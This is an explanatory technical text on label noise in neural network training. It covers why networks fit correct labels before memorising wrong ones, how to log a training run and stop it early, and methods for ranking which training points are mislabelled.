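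For the cow example to carry over to networks, photos of cows need to have similar Jacobians as well as similar pixels. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, proved that for very wide two-layer networks at the start of training, the smaller the angle between two inputs, the smaller the angle between their Jacobians. In experiments, this also held for networks with up to five layers. With two classes, a wrong label reverses the sign of the coefficient, so the summed gradient of the mislabelled examples in a class points almost exactly opposite to that of the correctly labelled ones. The two partly cancel, leaving the gradient that correct labels would have given, but shorter. If a share δ of the labels is wrong, the first step is 1 − 2δ times its normal length, which is a fifth when 40% of the labels are wrong.

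The advantage of correctly labelled points disappears during training. In one experiment, a network learned to tell the digits 7 and 9 apart with 40% of the labels wrong. At the start, the gradient of the correctly labelled points was about 1.5 times as large as that of the mislabelled ones, which matches the 60:40 ratio of correct to wrong labels. The ratio of the gradients fell steadily to about 1 by the time test error reached its lowest point, after which the network began to fit the wrong labels.

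With more classes, the true class does not need a majority, as long as it is the most common label among the points that belong to it. If errors spread evenly over the C − 1 wrong classes, each receives only a small share of them, and the starting ratio becomes (C − 1)(1 − δ)/δ. For ten digits with 80% wrong labels this is 2.25, so the correct labels still dominate at first, in line with the 83% figure above. If all the errors in a class go to the same wrong class, as when people mistake cows for camels but never for horses, the correct labels dominate only if they are more than half.

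Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin's proof treats the Jacobian as almost constant during training. This is accurate for extremely wide networks, but ordinary networks change their internal features as they learn. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) drops the assumption for a small two-layer convolutional network. Each artificial input has one patch with a signal that determines the class and another with random noise unique to that input. The paper proves that at one stage of training the network puts every point in its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Later, as the loss approaches zero, the network fits a fixed share of the wrong labels through the noise patches. One condition of the proof is that n times the squared length of the signal is of the same order as the squared length of a noise patch. Like the comparison between 30a and 0.5b, this weighs the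 support of many points against the unique detail of one.

### Errors that share a pattern

All these results rely on random errors, which have nothing in common with each other, whereas human errors are often similar. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared the two using CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 that people relabelled by hand. It reports that, at the same error rate, networks memorise wrong human labels more easily than artificial ones. Its explanation is that people tend to make mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

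Suppose 20 of the 100 cow photos were taken from far away, and 15 of these are labelled camel because the labellers could not see the animal clearly. Wrong labels then outnumber right ones by 15 to 5 along the feature "distant brown animal", so the gradient coefficient for that feature favours the wrong label. A network that picks up this feature learns to call distant cows camels as a shared pattern rather than one photo at a time. Most of these photos would therefore not count as memorised, like the ordinary cows on grass.

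Some correct labels are also fitted late. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) notes that the network's confidence in the true class rises slowly on hard images, so correctly labelled points can keep a high loss. The long-haired Highland cow is fitted late because almost no other photo moves the weights in a direction that helps fit it. True labels therefore tend to be fitted first across groups of points, but a late fit does not prove that a particular label is wrong.

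### When wrong labels are fitted first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a task in which networks fitted false labels before true ones. The networks learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after division by 113, so there were 113 possible answers. Liu and Lu trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and gave a share of these a random wrong answer. They used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set, so an epoch is a single update.

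Accuracy on the wrong answers rose earlier than accuracy on the right ones, both in networks too small to fit all the labels and in overparameterised ones, and with all four optimisers tested. The difference in speed was modest, but it was larger when fewer answers were wrong. The networks still learned the rule of addition internally, even while fitting the wrong answers.

Liu and Lu explain the reversal by asking how much one update helps each group. Let g_c be the summed gradient of the correctly labelled points and g_n that of the mislabelled ones. A small step against g_c + g_n lowers the average loss of each group at a rate proportional to

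s_c = g_c · (g_c + g_n) / (number of correctly labelled points),

s_n = g_n · (g_c + g_n) / (number of mislabelled points).

At the start of training, they found that g_c · g_n was negative, so the two groups' gradients partly opposed each other, but s_c and s_n were both positive, meaning that the update lowered both groups' losses. They argue that because the mislabelled group is small, the same update can have a larger effect on each of its points, so s_n can exceed s_c.

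Group size cannot be the whole explanation, because a smaller group also has a smaller summed gradient. In the cow example at p = 0.5, taking only the shared direction, g_c is 40 and g_n is −10. So s_c is 40 × 30/80 = 15 and s_n is −10 × 30/20 = −15, even though the mislabelled group is a quarter of the size. For s_n to be positive, the mislabelled points need some direction in which they support each other or receive support from the correctly labelled points.

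In modular addition, wrong labels probably have more shared support among the simplest features than correct ones. For a given first number, each second number has a different correct answer, so no two correctly labelled pairs with the same first number share a label. Wrong labels don't have this restriction. A mislabelled pair has on average about 0.5 other training pairs with the same first number and the same label, while a correctly labelled pair has only about 0.15 when 30% of the answers are wrong and about 0.025 when 5% are wrong. The same is true of the second number. A network that starts by learning which answers tend to go with each number would therefore get more help with the wrong labels, and the advantage would be greatest when errors are rare, as Liu and Lu observed. This explanation is a conjecture from the design of the task and not part of their analysis. If it is right,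 the reversal does not contradict the gradient account, because the labels with more shared support are still fitted first.

Liu and Lu also report the reversal on MNIST, with a three-layer network and full-batch training. The table below shows their figures and the chance level for the wrong labels. If each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the nine other digits, the chance level is a ninth of the error rate on correct labels.

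| Share of wrong labels | Epoch | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on wrong labels | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

After one update, the network misclassified about 97% of the correctly labelled images and matched the wrong labels about as often as chance would predict. The chance-corrected measure κ would be close to zero, so the MNIST figures are weak evidence that the network fitted wrong labels first. This objection does not apply to modular addition, where there are 112 possible wrong answers and chance agreement stays below 1%.

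Liu and Lu describe the effect as strongest in the first few full-batch updates, and do not claim that wrong labels are easier to learn in the long run. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches. Each batch contains different mislabelled points, so the push towards any one wrong label is not repeated at every step.

### Relying on early learning

Many methods for training on noisy data assume that networks usually fit true labels before false ones. *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea that points with a small loss are probably correctly labelled as a cornerstone of a vast number of such algorithms. *LiNC* (2026) depends directly on the order of fitting. It gives each training point a trust value and adjusts it by gradient descent during a warm-up phase. Trust in a label rises when the loss on that label is lower than the entropy of the predicted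 probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. For the photo with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is 0.83. The label cow has a loss of 0.41 and gains trust, while the label camel has a loss of 1.41 and loses it. If the network had fitted the false label camel first, the method would have raised its trust in that label instead.

For ordinary image data with random errors and small batches, the evidence that classifiers fit true labels first is strong enough to rely on. The risk that this order fails is higher in full-batch training and in tasks where no simple feature predicts the true label, such as arithmetic. A developer can test the order in a trial run by planting errors and comparing κ on those points with accuracy on the rest over the first epochs. If the real errors probably come from people, some of the planted errors should imitate likely confusions, such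 as labelling distant cows as camels, because random errors alone would understate the risk.

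## Finding when memorisation begins in a training run

Networks usually fit true labels before false ones, so many training runs include an epoch when the model has learned the shared patterns but few of the wrong labels. The developer cannot identify this epoch from the final loss and accuracy, and so has to keep a log from the start of training.

### What to log

After every epoch, the developer should run the model over the whole training set without updating the parameters and with random cropping and other alterations of the photos switched off. They should save, for each photo, the loss on its given label, the predicted class, and the probability of that class, which is the model's confidence. This has to be a separate pass because the loss that training software prints is averaged over an epoch while the parameters are changing. For 60,000 photos and 200 epochs, the three saved numbers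 take up about 144 MB.

The log also needs the accuracy on the given training labels and on a held-out set. If the developer knows some of the wrong labels, or has planted some, the log should also include M, R and κ. Planting errors in 2% of 60,000 labels gives 1,200 mislabelled points, enough to measure M to within about one percentage point when M is near 10%.

Logging once per epoch can be too coarse early in training. With 60,000 images and batches of 256, an epoch contains 235 updates, and a network can learn most of an easy task in that time. On larger datasets, it makes sense to log several times per epoch until held-out accuracy levels off.

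### What the phases look like

The most useful plot shows what the model predicts for the mislabelled points. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (Galatolo, Nilsson and colleagues, 2021), a replication project by four students, includes such a plot. The students gave 20% of CIFAR-10 images a wrong label and plotted how often, for these images, the network predicted the true class, the given label or neither. Early in training it mostly predicted the true class, but by epoch 50 it had memorised almost all the wrong labels.

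*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* measures the timing of the phases more precisely, using 89 training runs on MNIST. Each run trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers and 669,706 parameters for 200 epochs. Sixty runs spread the label errors evenly over the nine wrong digits, with ten runs at each of six noise rates from 0% to 100%. Another 20 runs used other ways of corrupting every label, and nine separated the effect of the starting parameters from the effect of which label errors were drawn. The table gives averages over ten runs.

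| Share of wrong labels | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch of best test accuracy | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Epoch at which M reaches 10% | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Epoch at which M reaches 50% | 18.2 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 23.2 |
| Epoch at which M reaches 90% | 44.2 | 44.5 | 49.8 | 71.8 |
| Best test accuracy | 97.3% | 96.5% | 94.8% | 86.3% |
| Test accuracy at epoch 200 | 85.5% | 65.9% | 43.0% | 20.0% |

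At epoch 5, when the network still predicted the true digit for most of the mislabelled images, M was at most 3%. Accuracy on the given labels was 79%, 59%, 39% and 20% at the four noise rates, almost exactly the share of labels that were correct. Early learning appears in an ordinary training curve as a plateau at this level. When the curve climbs above it, the network has started to fit wrong labels.

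Test accuracy peaked five to eight epochs before M reached 10%, so a 10% threshold would have triggered too late. The epoch when M stops falling and begins to rise is a better signal. Memorisation then took a long time to finish, especially at high noise.

None of these runs with wrong labels reached 99.9% training accuracy, so a network can memorise more than 95% of its wrong labels without interpolating. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of the Adam optimiser, every run interpolated, after a median of 113 to 122 epochs with wrong labels and 18 without. The epoch numbers are therefore specific to this network, dataset and optimiser. The order of events is more likely to hold in other settings, and it was the same on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, when the label errors were spread evenly.

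### Signs that need no known errors

Developers usually don't know which labels in a real dataset are wrong. In that case, the simplest sign of memorisation is a gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy, provided the held-out labels come from the same source and contain the same kinds of error. This gap equals the average memorisation score in expectation, so it should stay near zero until memorisation begins.

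To read the gap, it helps to know how label errors distort held-out accuracy. Suppose that a share η of the labels is wrong and that the errors spread evenly over the other classes, of which there are c − 1. A correct prediction disagrees with the label with probability η, and a wrong prediction agrees with it by luck with probability η/(c − 1). The error measured on noisy labels is therefore

noisy error = η + (1 − cη/(c − 1)) × true error,

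as Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show. In the digit runs with 40% noise, the best true accuracy of 96.5% would appear as about 58% on equally noisy held-out labels. Training accuracy was 59% around the same epoch, so the gap would be about one point. By epoch 200, true accuracy had fallen to 65.9%, which would appear as 41%, while training accuracy had risen to 98.7%. The gap would then be about 58 points.

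Researchers have also looked for signals that use only the model's predictions. The digit study tested one called statistical complexity, which multiplies a prediction's entropy by its distance from a uniform prediction, both scaled between 0 and 1. For the photo with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, this is 0.75 × 0.27, or about 0.20. Complexity is zero for a uniform prediction and for a completely certain one, so its average over the training set rises and then falls as the model becomes confident.

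Before the main runs, the experimenters wrote down ten hypotheses with pass marks. Five passed, four failed and one turned out to be untestable. The failures all concerned complexity and related measures:

- Two measures of how much predictions vary within groups of images were supposed to peak between the epochs at which M reached 10% and 90%, in at least 80% of runs. One did so in all 40 runs, which is weak evidence because that period is so long. The other did so in only 55%.
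- Each image's complexity was supposed to identify wrong labels almost as well as the best existing score, but it did much worse.
- The epoch of the complexity peak was supposed to stay nearly the same when all the logits were doubled or halved. The rank correlation between the original and new peak epochs was 0.46 after doubling and 0.75 after halving, against a pass mark of 0.8.
- Plots of average entropy against average distance from uniform were supposed to look alike for runs that differed only in their random seed. The differences between such runs were larger than those between some noise rates.

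The earlier runs did not interpolate, so they could not test the hypothesis that complexity would stop distinguishing runs with wrong labels from clean runs after interpolation. The later runs with SGD did interpolate, and complexity still distinguished the two.

Some of the pass marks were lenient and others very hard to meet, as the paper acknowledges, so the number of passes is not very informative. The timing of the complexity peak is more useful. With 20% and 40% noise, the peak came at epochs 3.7 and 5.7, close to when test accuracy was highest. With 60% and 80% noise, it came at epochs 19.8 and 31.8, well into memorisation. Average confidence at the peak was about 0.6 for every noise rate from 40% upwards, which probably explains the delay. A model that treats all images of a digit alike and matches the label frequencies gives the true digit a probability of 0.4 at 60% noise and 0.2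 at 80%, so it can reach an average confidence of 0.6 only by fitting individual labels.

### The spread of the gradients

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, looked for the start of memorisation in the gradients of the network's last layer. These take little computation, because the gradient for the weight between feature j and class k is (p_k − y_k) times the value of feature j, and an ordinary forward pass provides both factors. If a photo's gradient coefficient, the vector of p_k − y_k values, is (0.67, −0.76, 0.09), its last-layer gradient consists of the feature values multiplied by each of these three numbers in turn.

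The effective rank measures how many directions these gradients spread over:

1. Compute the last-layer gradient of every image in a fixed sample. Bathula and Joshi used 4,096 images for CIFAR-10.
2. Subtract the average gradient from each one.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the resulting scatter matrix, which give the amount of variation along each of a set of perpendicular directions.
4. Divide each eigenvalue by their sum, so that the results q₁, q₂, … are shares that add up to 1.
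5. Calculate exp(−Σ q_k ln q_k).

The effective rank is 2 if the variation is split equally between two directions, and 1.38 if it is split 90% to 10%. Extra variation along a direction raises the effective rank only if that direction's share is below one divided by the current effective rank. At an effective rank of 29, that threshold is about 3.4%.

Bathula and Joshi argue that wrong labels add variation in such weak directions, or in directions that the correctly labelled images do not use. In their experiments, effective rank rose while the networks fitted the wrong labels and fell afterwards. Smaller gradients alone would not explain the fall, because multiplying all the gradients by the same number leaves the shares unchanged. Their theorems describe a single saved copy of a network, so the evidence for the rise and fall over a whole run comes from the experiments.

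The effective rank peaked higher when more labels were wrong. For a standard 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the peak averaged 29 with clean labels, 63 with 20% wrong labels, 79 with 40% and 97 with 60%. Mislabelled images were largely responsible for the peak. Bathula and Joshi removed each image in turn, recalculated the effective rank at the peak, and ranked the images by how much their removal lowered it. With half the labels wrong, mislabelled images made up 95% of the top 100 for the 18-layer network, 96% for a smaller convolutional network and 69% for a vision transformer. With human labels from CIFAR-10N, about 40% of which were wrong, the figure was 94%. Correctly labelled images with a high loss contributed almost nothing, so the ranking did not just pick out hard images.

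Effective rank is less convincing as a way of dating memorisation. Bathula and Joshi defined onset as the first epoch at which effective rank had made 20% of its total rise, so it can only be identified after the run ends. On CIFAR-10N, this onset came 29 epochs before test accuracy visibly fell, with a standard deviation of 13 epochs across five runs. For the vision transformer, the lead depended more on the thresholds they chose. They do not present effective rank as a stopping rule. It can help explain a finished run or compare runs with the same network and sample of images, but a developer would need a clean run for comparison to tell whether a peak of 60 is high.

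### Stopping with held-out labels

Early stopping means keeping the model from an earlier epoch instead of the last one. The standard method is to save the model whenever accuracy on a held-out set improves and to stop training after a fixed number of epochs (the patience) without improvement.

If the developer has checked the held-out labels by hand, this method directly targets the true error. Toner and Storkey's formula shows that unchecked labels can also work if their errors are evenly spread. The model with the lowest error on the noisy labels then also has the lowest true error, as long as the factor multiplying the true error in the formula is positive. With ten classes, it is positive at any noise rate below 90%.

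The factor shrinks as noise increases, however, which makes a small held-out set unreliable. At 80% noise it is 0.11, so a model that is ten points better on true labels is only about one point better on noisy ones. Five hundred noisy labels then measure true accuracy with a standard error of about 16 points, compared with about 1.5 points for 500 checked labels. Comparisons between epochs are more precise than these figures suggest, because every epoch is evaluated on the same images and the errors partly cancel. Even so, at high noise a few hundred checked labels are far more useful than the same number of unchecked ones.

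When label errors concentrate on one class, a worse model can score higher on the noisy labels. Suppose that 40% of the cows are labelled camel and the rest are labelled cow. A model that classifies 96% of held-out cows as cow and 4% as horse agrees with 57.6% of the labels. A model that classifies 90% as cow and 10% as camel agrees with 58%, although it makes more than twice as many mistakes. If more than half of the cows were labelled camel, a model that classified every cow as a camel would score highest. Toner and Storkey call noise class-preserving when the errors don't change the most likely label for any input. They report that using noisy labels to decide when to stop training also worked well in experiments with uneven noise, although their theory guarantees it only for evenly spread errors.

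### Stopping without held-out labels

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes Label Wave, an early-stopping rule that uses only the training set. After each epoch, it counts the training points whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. It averages this count over the last k epochs and keeps the model from the epoch where the average reaches its first local minimum.

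The rule relies on a pattern seen in networks trained with some wrong labels. The count falls while the network learns shared patterns and its predictions settle. It rises when the network begins to fit wrong labels, which also disturbs its predictions for correctly labelled points. In the paper's CIFAR-10 example with 40% noise, after this turning point, more than half of the correctly labelled images no longer kept a correct prediction for eight epochs in a row. Later the count falls again as the network settles on the individual labels.

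At noise rates from 20% to 80%, the model that Label Wave chose had a test accuracy within one percentage point of the best in the run. With human labelling errors, the gap was 0.25 points on CIFAR-10N and 0.44 on CIFAR-100N.

Yuan and colleagues also found that Label Wave beat held-out stopping. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 81.6% test accuracy, compared with 80.3% when they held out 5% of the training images and 77.4% when they held out 30%. Much of this advantage probably comes from the extra training data. In the digit study, the held-out images came from the test set, so both methods had the same training data, and they performed similarly. The table shows how many points of test accuracy each rule lost compared with the best epoch when errors were spread evenly.

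| Stopping rule | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last epoch | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss stops falling | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak of average complexity | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| 5,000 noisy held-out labels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 500 noisy held-out labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave, k = 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
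| Label Wave, k = 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Stopping when the training loss levels off is hardly better than not stopping at all, because the loss keeps falling throughout memorisation. Stopping at the complexity peak passed its pre-specified test only because it was compared with these two weak rules.

### When the rules fail

Stopping at the right epoch matters more when label noise is high. At 80% noise, test accuracy peaked at epoch 3 and then fell quickly, so a smoothing window that delayed Label Wave by an epoch or two lowered accuracy considerably, by 5.6 points with k = 5. A short window is therefore better when the developer suspects many label errors, and saving the model several times per epoch should help.

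Label Wave has no clear turning point to find when there is little or no label noise. Yuan and colleagues say that the method does not apply in that case, or when strong regularisation already prevents the network from fitting wrong labels. On digits with clean labels, its stopping epoch varied from 12 to 37 depending on the patience, but test accuracy barely changed over those epochs, so the loss in accuracy was at most about half a point.

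Under pair-flip noise, where every mislabelled digit gets the label of the next digit, the complexity peak came in the first one or two epochs. Stopping there lost an average of 4.7 points on the digits over noise rates from 10% to 40%. Using Label Wave to choose the stopping point lost 0.9 points, and using 1,000 noisy held-out labels lost 0.7. On Fashion-MNIST, these two rules lost 1.7 and 2.0 points respectively. Neither rule failed, but the experiments kept the noise below 50%, so the true class was still the most common label.

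Early stopping fails most seriously when a network learns the general rule late. Liu and Lu trained networks on modular addition for 200,000 full-batch epochs, and the networks fitted wrong answers first. With SGD, accuracy on new pairs was still low but rising at the end. Stopping after ten epochs without improvement would probably end such a run before the network had learned to add. Early stopping may not even be necessary in that task. With 80% of the answers wrong, Liu and Lu recovered nearly perfect test accuracy from a trained network by keeping only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights. This works because the solution to modular addition is known to be periodic. No comparable structure is known for image classes.

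For image data with a moderate share of label errors, a held-out set of at least 1,000 points from the same source is the safest default, and Label Wave is a good substitute when labelled data are scarce. The developer can use the held-out photos to choose the stopping epoch, then retrain on all the data, including those photos, for that many epochs. Before relying on either method for an unfamiliar task, it is worth letting one run continue long after training accuracy levels off, to see whether held-out accuracy rises again. Stopping early also prevents the model from learning correctly labelled examples that it fits late, such as the Highland cow, which can lower accuracy on small groups.

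## Finding which training points are mislabelled

Early stopping limits how many wrong labels a model memorises but does not identify them. To correct them, the developer has to rank the training points by how suspicious they look and decide how far down the ranking to go. Most rankings rely on early learning and use the log of a single training run.

### What each signal measures

Suppose a network is learning to tell cows from camels, and the developer tracks two photos labelled "camel", one showing a camel and the other a cow. The margin is the logit of the given label minus the highest other logit, so it is positive when the network predicts the label. Over five epochs, the camel photo's margins are −0.2, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the cow photo's are −0.5, −2, −1.5, 0.5 and 3. With two classes, a margin of m gives the label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so the margins determine every value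 in the table.

| Signal | Camel labelled camel | Cow labelled camel |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after the last epoch | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Average loss | 0.26 | 1.07 |
| Average margin (area under the margin) | 1.96 | −0.10 |
| Epochs with a wrong prediction | 1 | 3 |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 0 |
| Early error norm (first three epochs) | 0.44 | 1.09 |
| Average probability of the label (confidence) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
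| Standard deviation of that probability (variability) | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Margin of the averaged probabilities | 1.38 | −0.20 |

By the fifth epoch the network fits the labels of both photos well, and many correctly labelled photos also have a loss of 0.05. The final loss is therefore no help in identifying the mislabelled photo, but the averages over the run still separate the two.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) point out in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* that many published methods differ mainly in how they measure the disagreement between prediction and label, and in how they combine these measurements across epochs. The simplest methods use the current loss. Co-teaching trains two networks, and in every batch each network picks the points with the smallest loss for the other to learn from. This exchange makes a network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes, but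 the developer has to guess the noise rate to set the share of points to keep. DivideMix avoids the guess by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the losses after each epoch. It treats a point as clean if the point has a high probability of belonging to the low-loss curve.

The area under the margin, which Pleiss and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a point's average margin over training. A forgetting event, a term from Toneva and colleagues, occurs when the network predicts a point's label in one epoch and a different class in the next. The mislabelled cow has no forgetting events, because the network fails to predict its given label three times and then predicts it every time after that. Frequent forgetting suggests that a point is near the boundary between classes, and such a point can be correctly labelled.

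The early error norm, from Paul and colleagues, is the length of the gradient coefficient p − y in the first epochs. For the photo with probabilities of 0.67 for cow, 0.24 for camel and 0.09 for horse, it is 0.42 if the label is cow and 1.02 if the label is camel. Like the loss, it depends mainly on the probability of the given label. In the digit runs of *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, the error norm and the loss ranked the training points almost identically over the first ten epochs.

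Dataset cartography plots each training point by its confidence and its variability. Confidence is the probability of the given label, not of the predicted class, averaged over epochs, and variability is how much that probability changes between epochs. Points with low confidence and low variability are usually suspected of being mislabelled, because the network gives their labels low probability throughout training. A mislabelled point can still have high variability if the network memorises it during those epochs.

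If a log contains the loss on each label, the developer can calculate the label's probability as e^(−loss). Calculating the margin also requires the highest probability among the other classes, because the margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, with the label's on top. Logging this second probability adds one number per photo per epoch.

### Deciding how many points to flag

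Pleiss and colleagues set a threshold for the average margin by adding an artificial class. In the task with cows, camels and horses, the developer would relabel a random subset of photos as this fourth class. These threshold samples all have wrong labels, so their average margins indicate the margins to expect from mislabelled photos in that run. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes the cut-off as the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' average margins. The developer flags the other photos whose average margins fall below it, then repeats the run with a different subset to score the photos used as threshold samples.

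This cut-off catches about 99% of the errors that behave like the threshold samples, but it does not limit how many correctly labelled photos fall below it. It can also miss human errors that share a pattern, such as distant cows labelled camel, because these reach higher margins than random errors.

Confident learning estimates the number of errors directly, using predictions for points that the model did not train on:

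1. Divide the training set into several parts. For each part, train a model on the others and record its predicted probabilities for the part left out.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the points that carry its label. This average is the class threshold.
3. Assign each point to the class whose threshold its probability exceeds, or to the most probable one if there are several. Some points exceed none.
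4. For each label, count how many points went to each class, and scale the counts up to the total number of points with that label.
5. Flag the estimated number of errors within each label, starting with the points whose label has the lowest probability.

Suppose 1,000 photos are labelled camel, and the procedure assigns 720 to camel and 80 to cow, leaving 200 unassigned. Cows make up 10% of the 800 assigned photos, so the developer flags 10% of all 1,000, choosing the 100 with the lowest probability of camel. Several variants share steps 1 to 4, and step 5 describes the one that prunes by class.

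The estimated number of mislabelled points can be far off even when the points are ranked well by how likely they are to be mislabelled. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) reports that confident learning found only about 42% of the mislabelled images in PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays. Its ranking was often about as good as that of the paper's own method, so the threshold for flagging images caused much of the shortfall.

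### How well the rankings find human errors

To compare the methods without choosing thresholds, Pickler and colleagues had each one flag exactly as many points as there were wrong labels. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that each method missed. This is also the percentage of flagged points whose labels were correct, because a method that flags this many points must flag one correctly labelled point for every wrong label it misses.

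CIFAR-10N appears in two versions. The one with 9% errors uses the majority vote of several annotators, and the one with 40% uses a wrong label wherever any annotator gave one. Clothing1M and Food-101N contain photos with labels collected from the web. In the last two columns, 20% of CIFAR-10 labels were deliberately made wrong. The errors are spread over all classes in one column, while in the pair-flip column each class's errors all go to one other class.

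| Signal | CIFAR-10N, 9% | CIFAR-10N, 40% | Clothing1M, 38% | Food-101N, 19% | Spread, 20% | Pair-flip, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the last epoch | 34 | 16 | 32 | 44 | 9 | 13 |
| Average loss | 26 | 17 | 32 | 36 | 8 | 16 |
| Area under the margin | 24 | 13 | 29 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| Epochs with a wrong prediction | 24 | 13 | 30 | 33 | 8 | 6 |
| Cartography confidence | 25 | 15 | 32 | 33 | 8 | 8 |
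| Margin of averaged probabilities | 23 | 13 | 28 | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| Confident learning, pruned by class | 37 | 17 | 38 | 45 | 9 | 33 |

Real labelling errors are harder to find than random ones. The best method missed 23% of the errors in the version of CIFAR-10N with 9% of labels wrong, but only 7% of the randomly spread errors in CIFAR-10. It still did far better than chance on CIFAR-10N, since flagging 9% of the images at random would miss 91% of the errors.

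Averaging over epochs usually worked better than using the last epoch alone. Margins had the clearest advantage over the loss when label errors were concentrated in one class, and a constructed example shows a possible reason. If a fifth of all cow photos are labelled camel, the network may give one of these mislabelled photos a probability of 0.8 for cow and 0.2 for camel. A blurred but correctly labelled photo might get 0.15 for its label and 0.2 for the most likely class, with the rest spread over others. Ranking by loss puts the blurred photo first as the likelier error because its loss is higher, 1.90 against 1.61, but ranking by margin puts the mislabelled cow first because its margin is lower, −1.39 against −0.29.

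The margin of the averaged probabilities is a sensible default because it ranked near the top in all 17 settings that Pickler and colleagues tested, including seven tabular datasets. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports a further gain from calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right.

Confident learning did worse despite its extra training runs. Pickler and colleagues suggest this is because each model learns from less data and probabilities from different models may not be comparable. On three tabular datasets where the networks had already memorised many wrong labels, predictions for left-out points did help the methods that use a single epoch. Developers can usually avoid this memorisation by using earlier epochs.

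All these methods need the true class to be common among the points that belong together. In Clothing1M, one class had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most methods did no better than chance on that class.

The choice of epochs to average over also matters. The digit study measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled point ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Guessing scores 0.5. The average loss over the first 10 epochs scored 0.999 with 20% wrong labels and 0.977 with 80%. The average over the first 50 epochs scored 0.998 with 20% wrong labels but only 0.722 with 80%. The longer average included many epochs after memorisation had set in.

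### When only the final model is available

A developer who takes over a finished model may have no training log. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image networks for 40 epochs, by which time the networks' predictions matched 99–100% of the wrong labels. On the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels, a vision transformer's loss separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.98 after two epochs but 0.76 at the end.

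An alternative audit uses the gradient of each point's loss, which equals a pattern over the weights multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the given label. Memorisation shrinks 1 − p towards zero, but dividing the gradient by its total size removes that factor. The audit takes the gradient's absolute values in the network's last four blocks, scales them to add up to 1, and averages them over the points of each label. It then relabels each point as the other class with the most similar average pattern, recomputes the gradient, and flags the point if the new label fits its pattern better than the old one.

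On the same CIFAR-10N labels, this ranking had an AUROC of 0.965 at the end of training. The audit flagged 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of the points it flagged were wrong. On CIFAR-100N, which has human labels for 100 classes, it found 45% of the wrong labels. It found 28% of the errors in which the wrong label was in the same broad category as the true one, compared with 54% of the other errors.

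Li, Fan and colleagues also retrained the networks without the flagged points. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 percentage points on average, while removing the same number of random training points changed it by less than two percentage points. Confident learning gave the same accuracy as the audit after retraining in the 11 settings they compared, but it needed four extra training runs and was less precise. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, confident learning flagged 4.6% of the images and the audit flagged 1.0%. Some of the flagged images may really be mislabelled, since the original labels are not perfect.

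### Rare and correct points that look mislabelled

False alarms become a bigger problem as labels get cleaner. Suppose a method finds 98% of the wrong labels and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. If 40% of the labels are wrong, 87% of the flagged points are real errors. If only 5% are wrong, 34% are, and a developer who deletes everything flagged loses about two correctly labelled points for each mislabelled one.

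Counts of false alarms are comparable between methods only when each method flags the same number of points. In *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 5% of the images in CIFAR-10, mostly by giving them random wrong labels. Their cleaner combined the average error norm with two measures of how an image's internal representation compares with others, then sorted the images into groups with a mixture model. With two groups, it found 98% of the corrupted images but also removed 10% of the clean ones, about 4,900 images. With three groups, it removed 30% of the clean ones. The three-group version also ranked the images somewhat worse, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.98, but most of its extra false alarms came from removing more images. When both versions removed the same number, their precision was practically identical.

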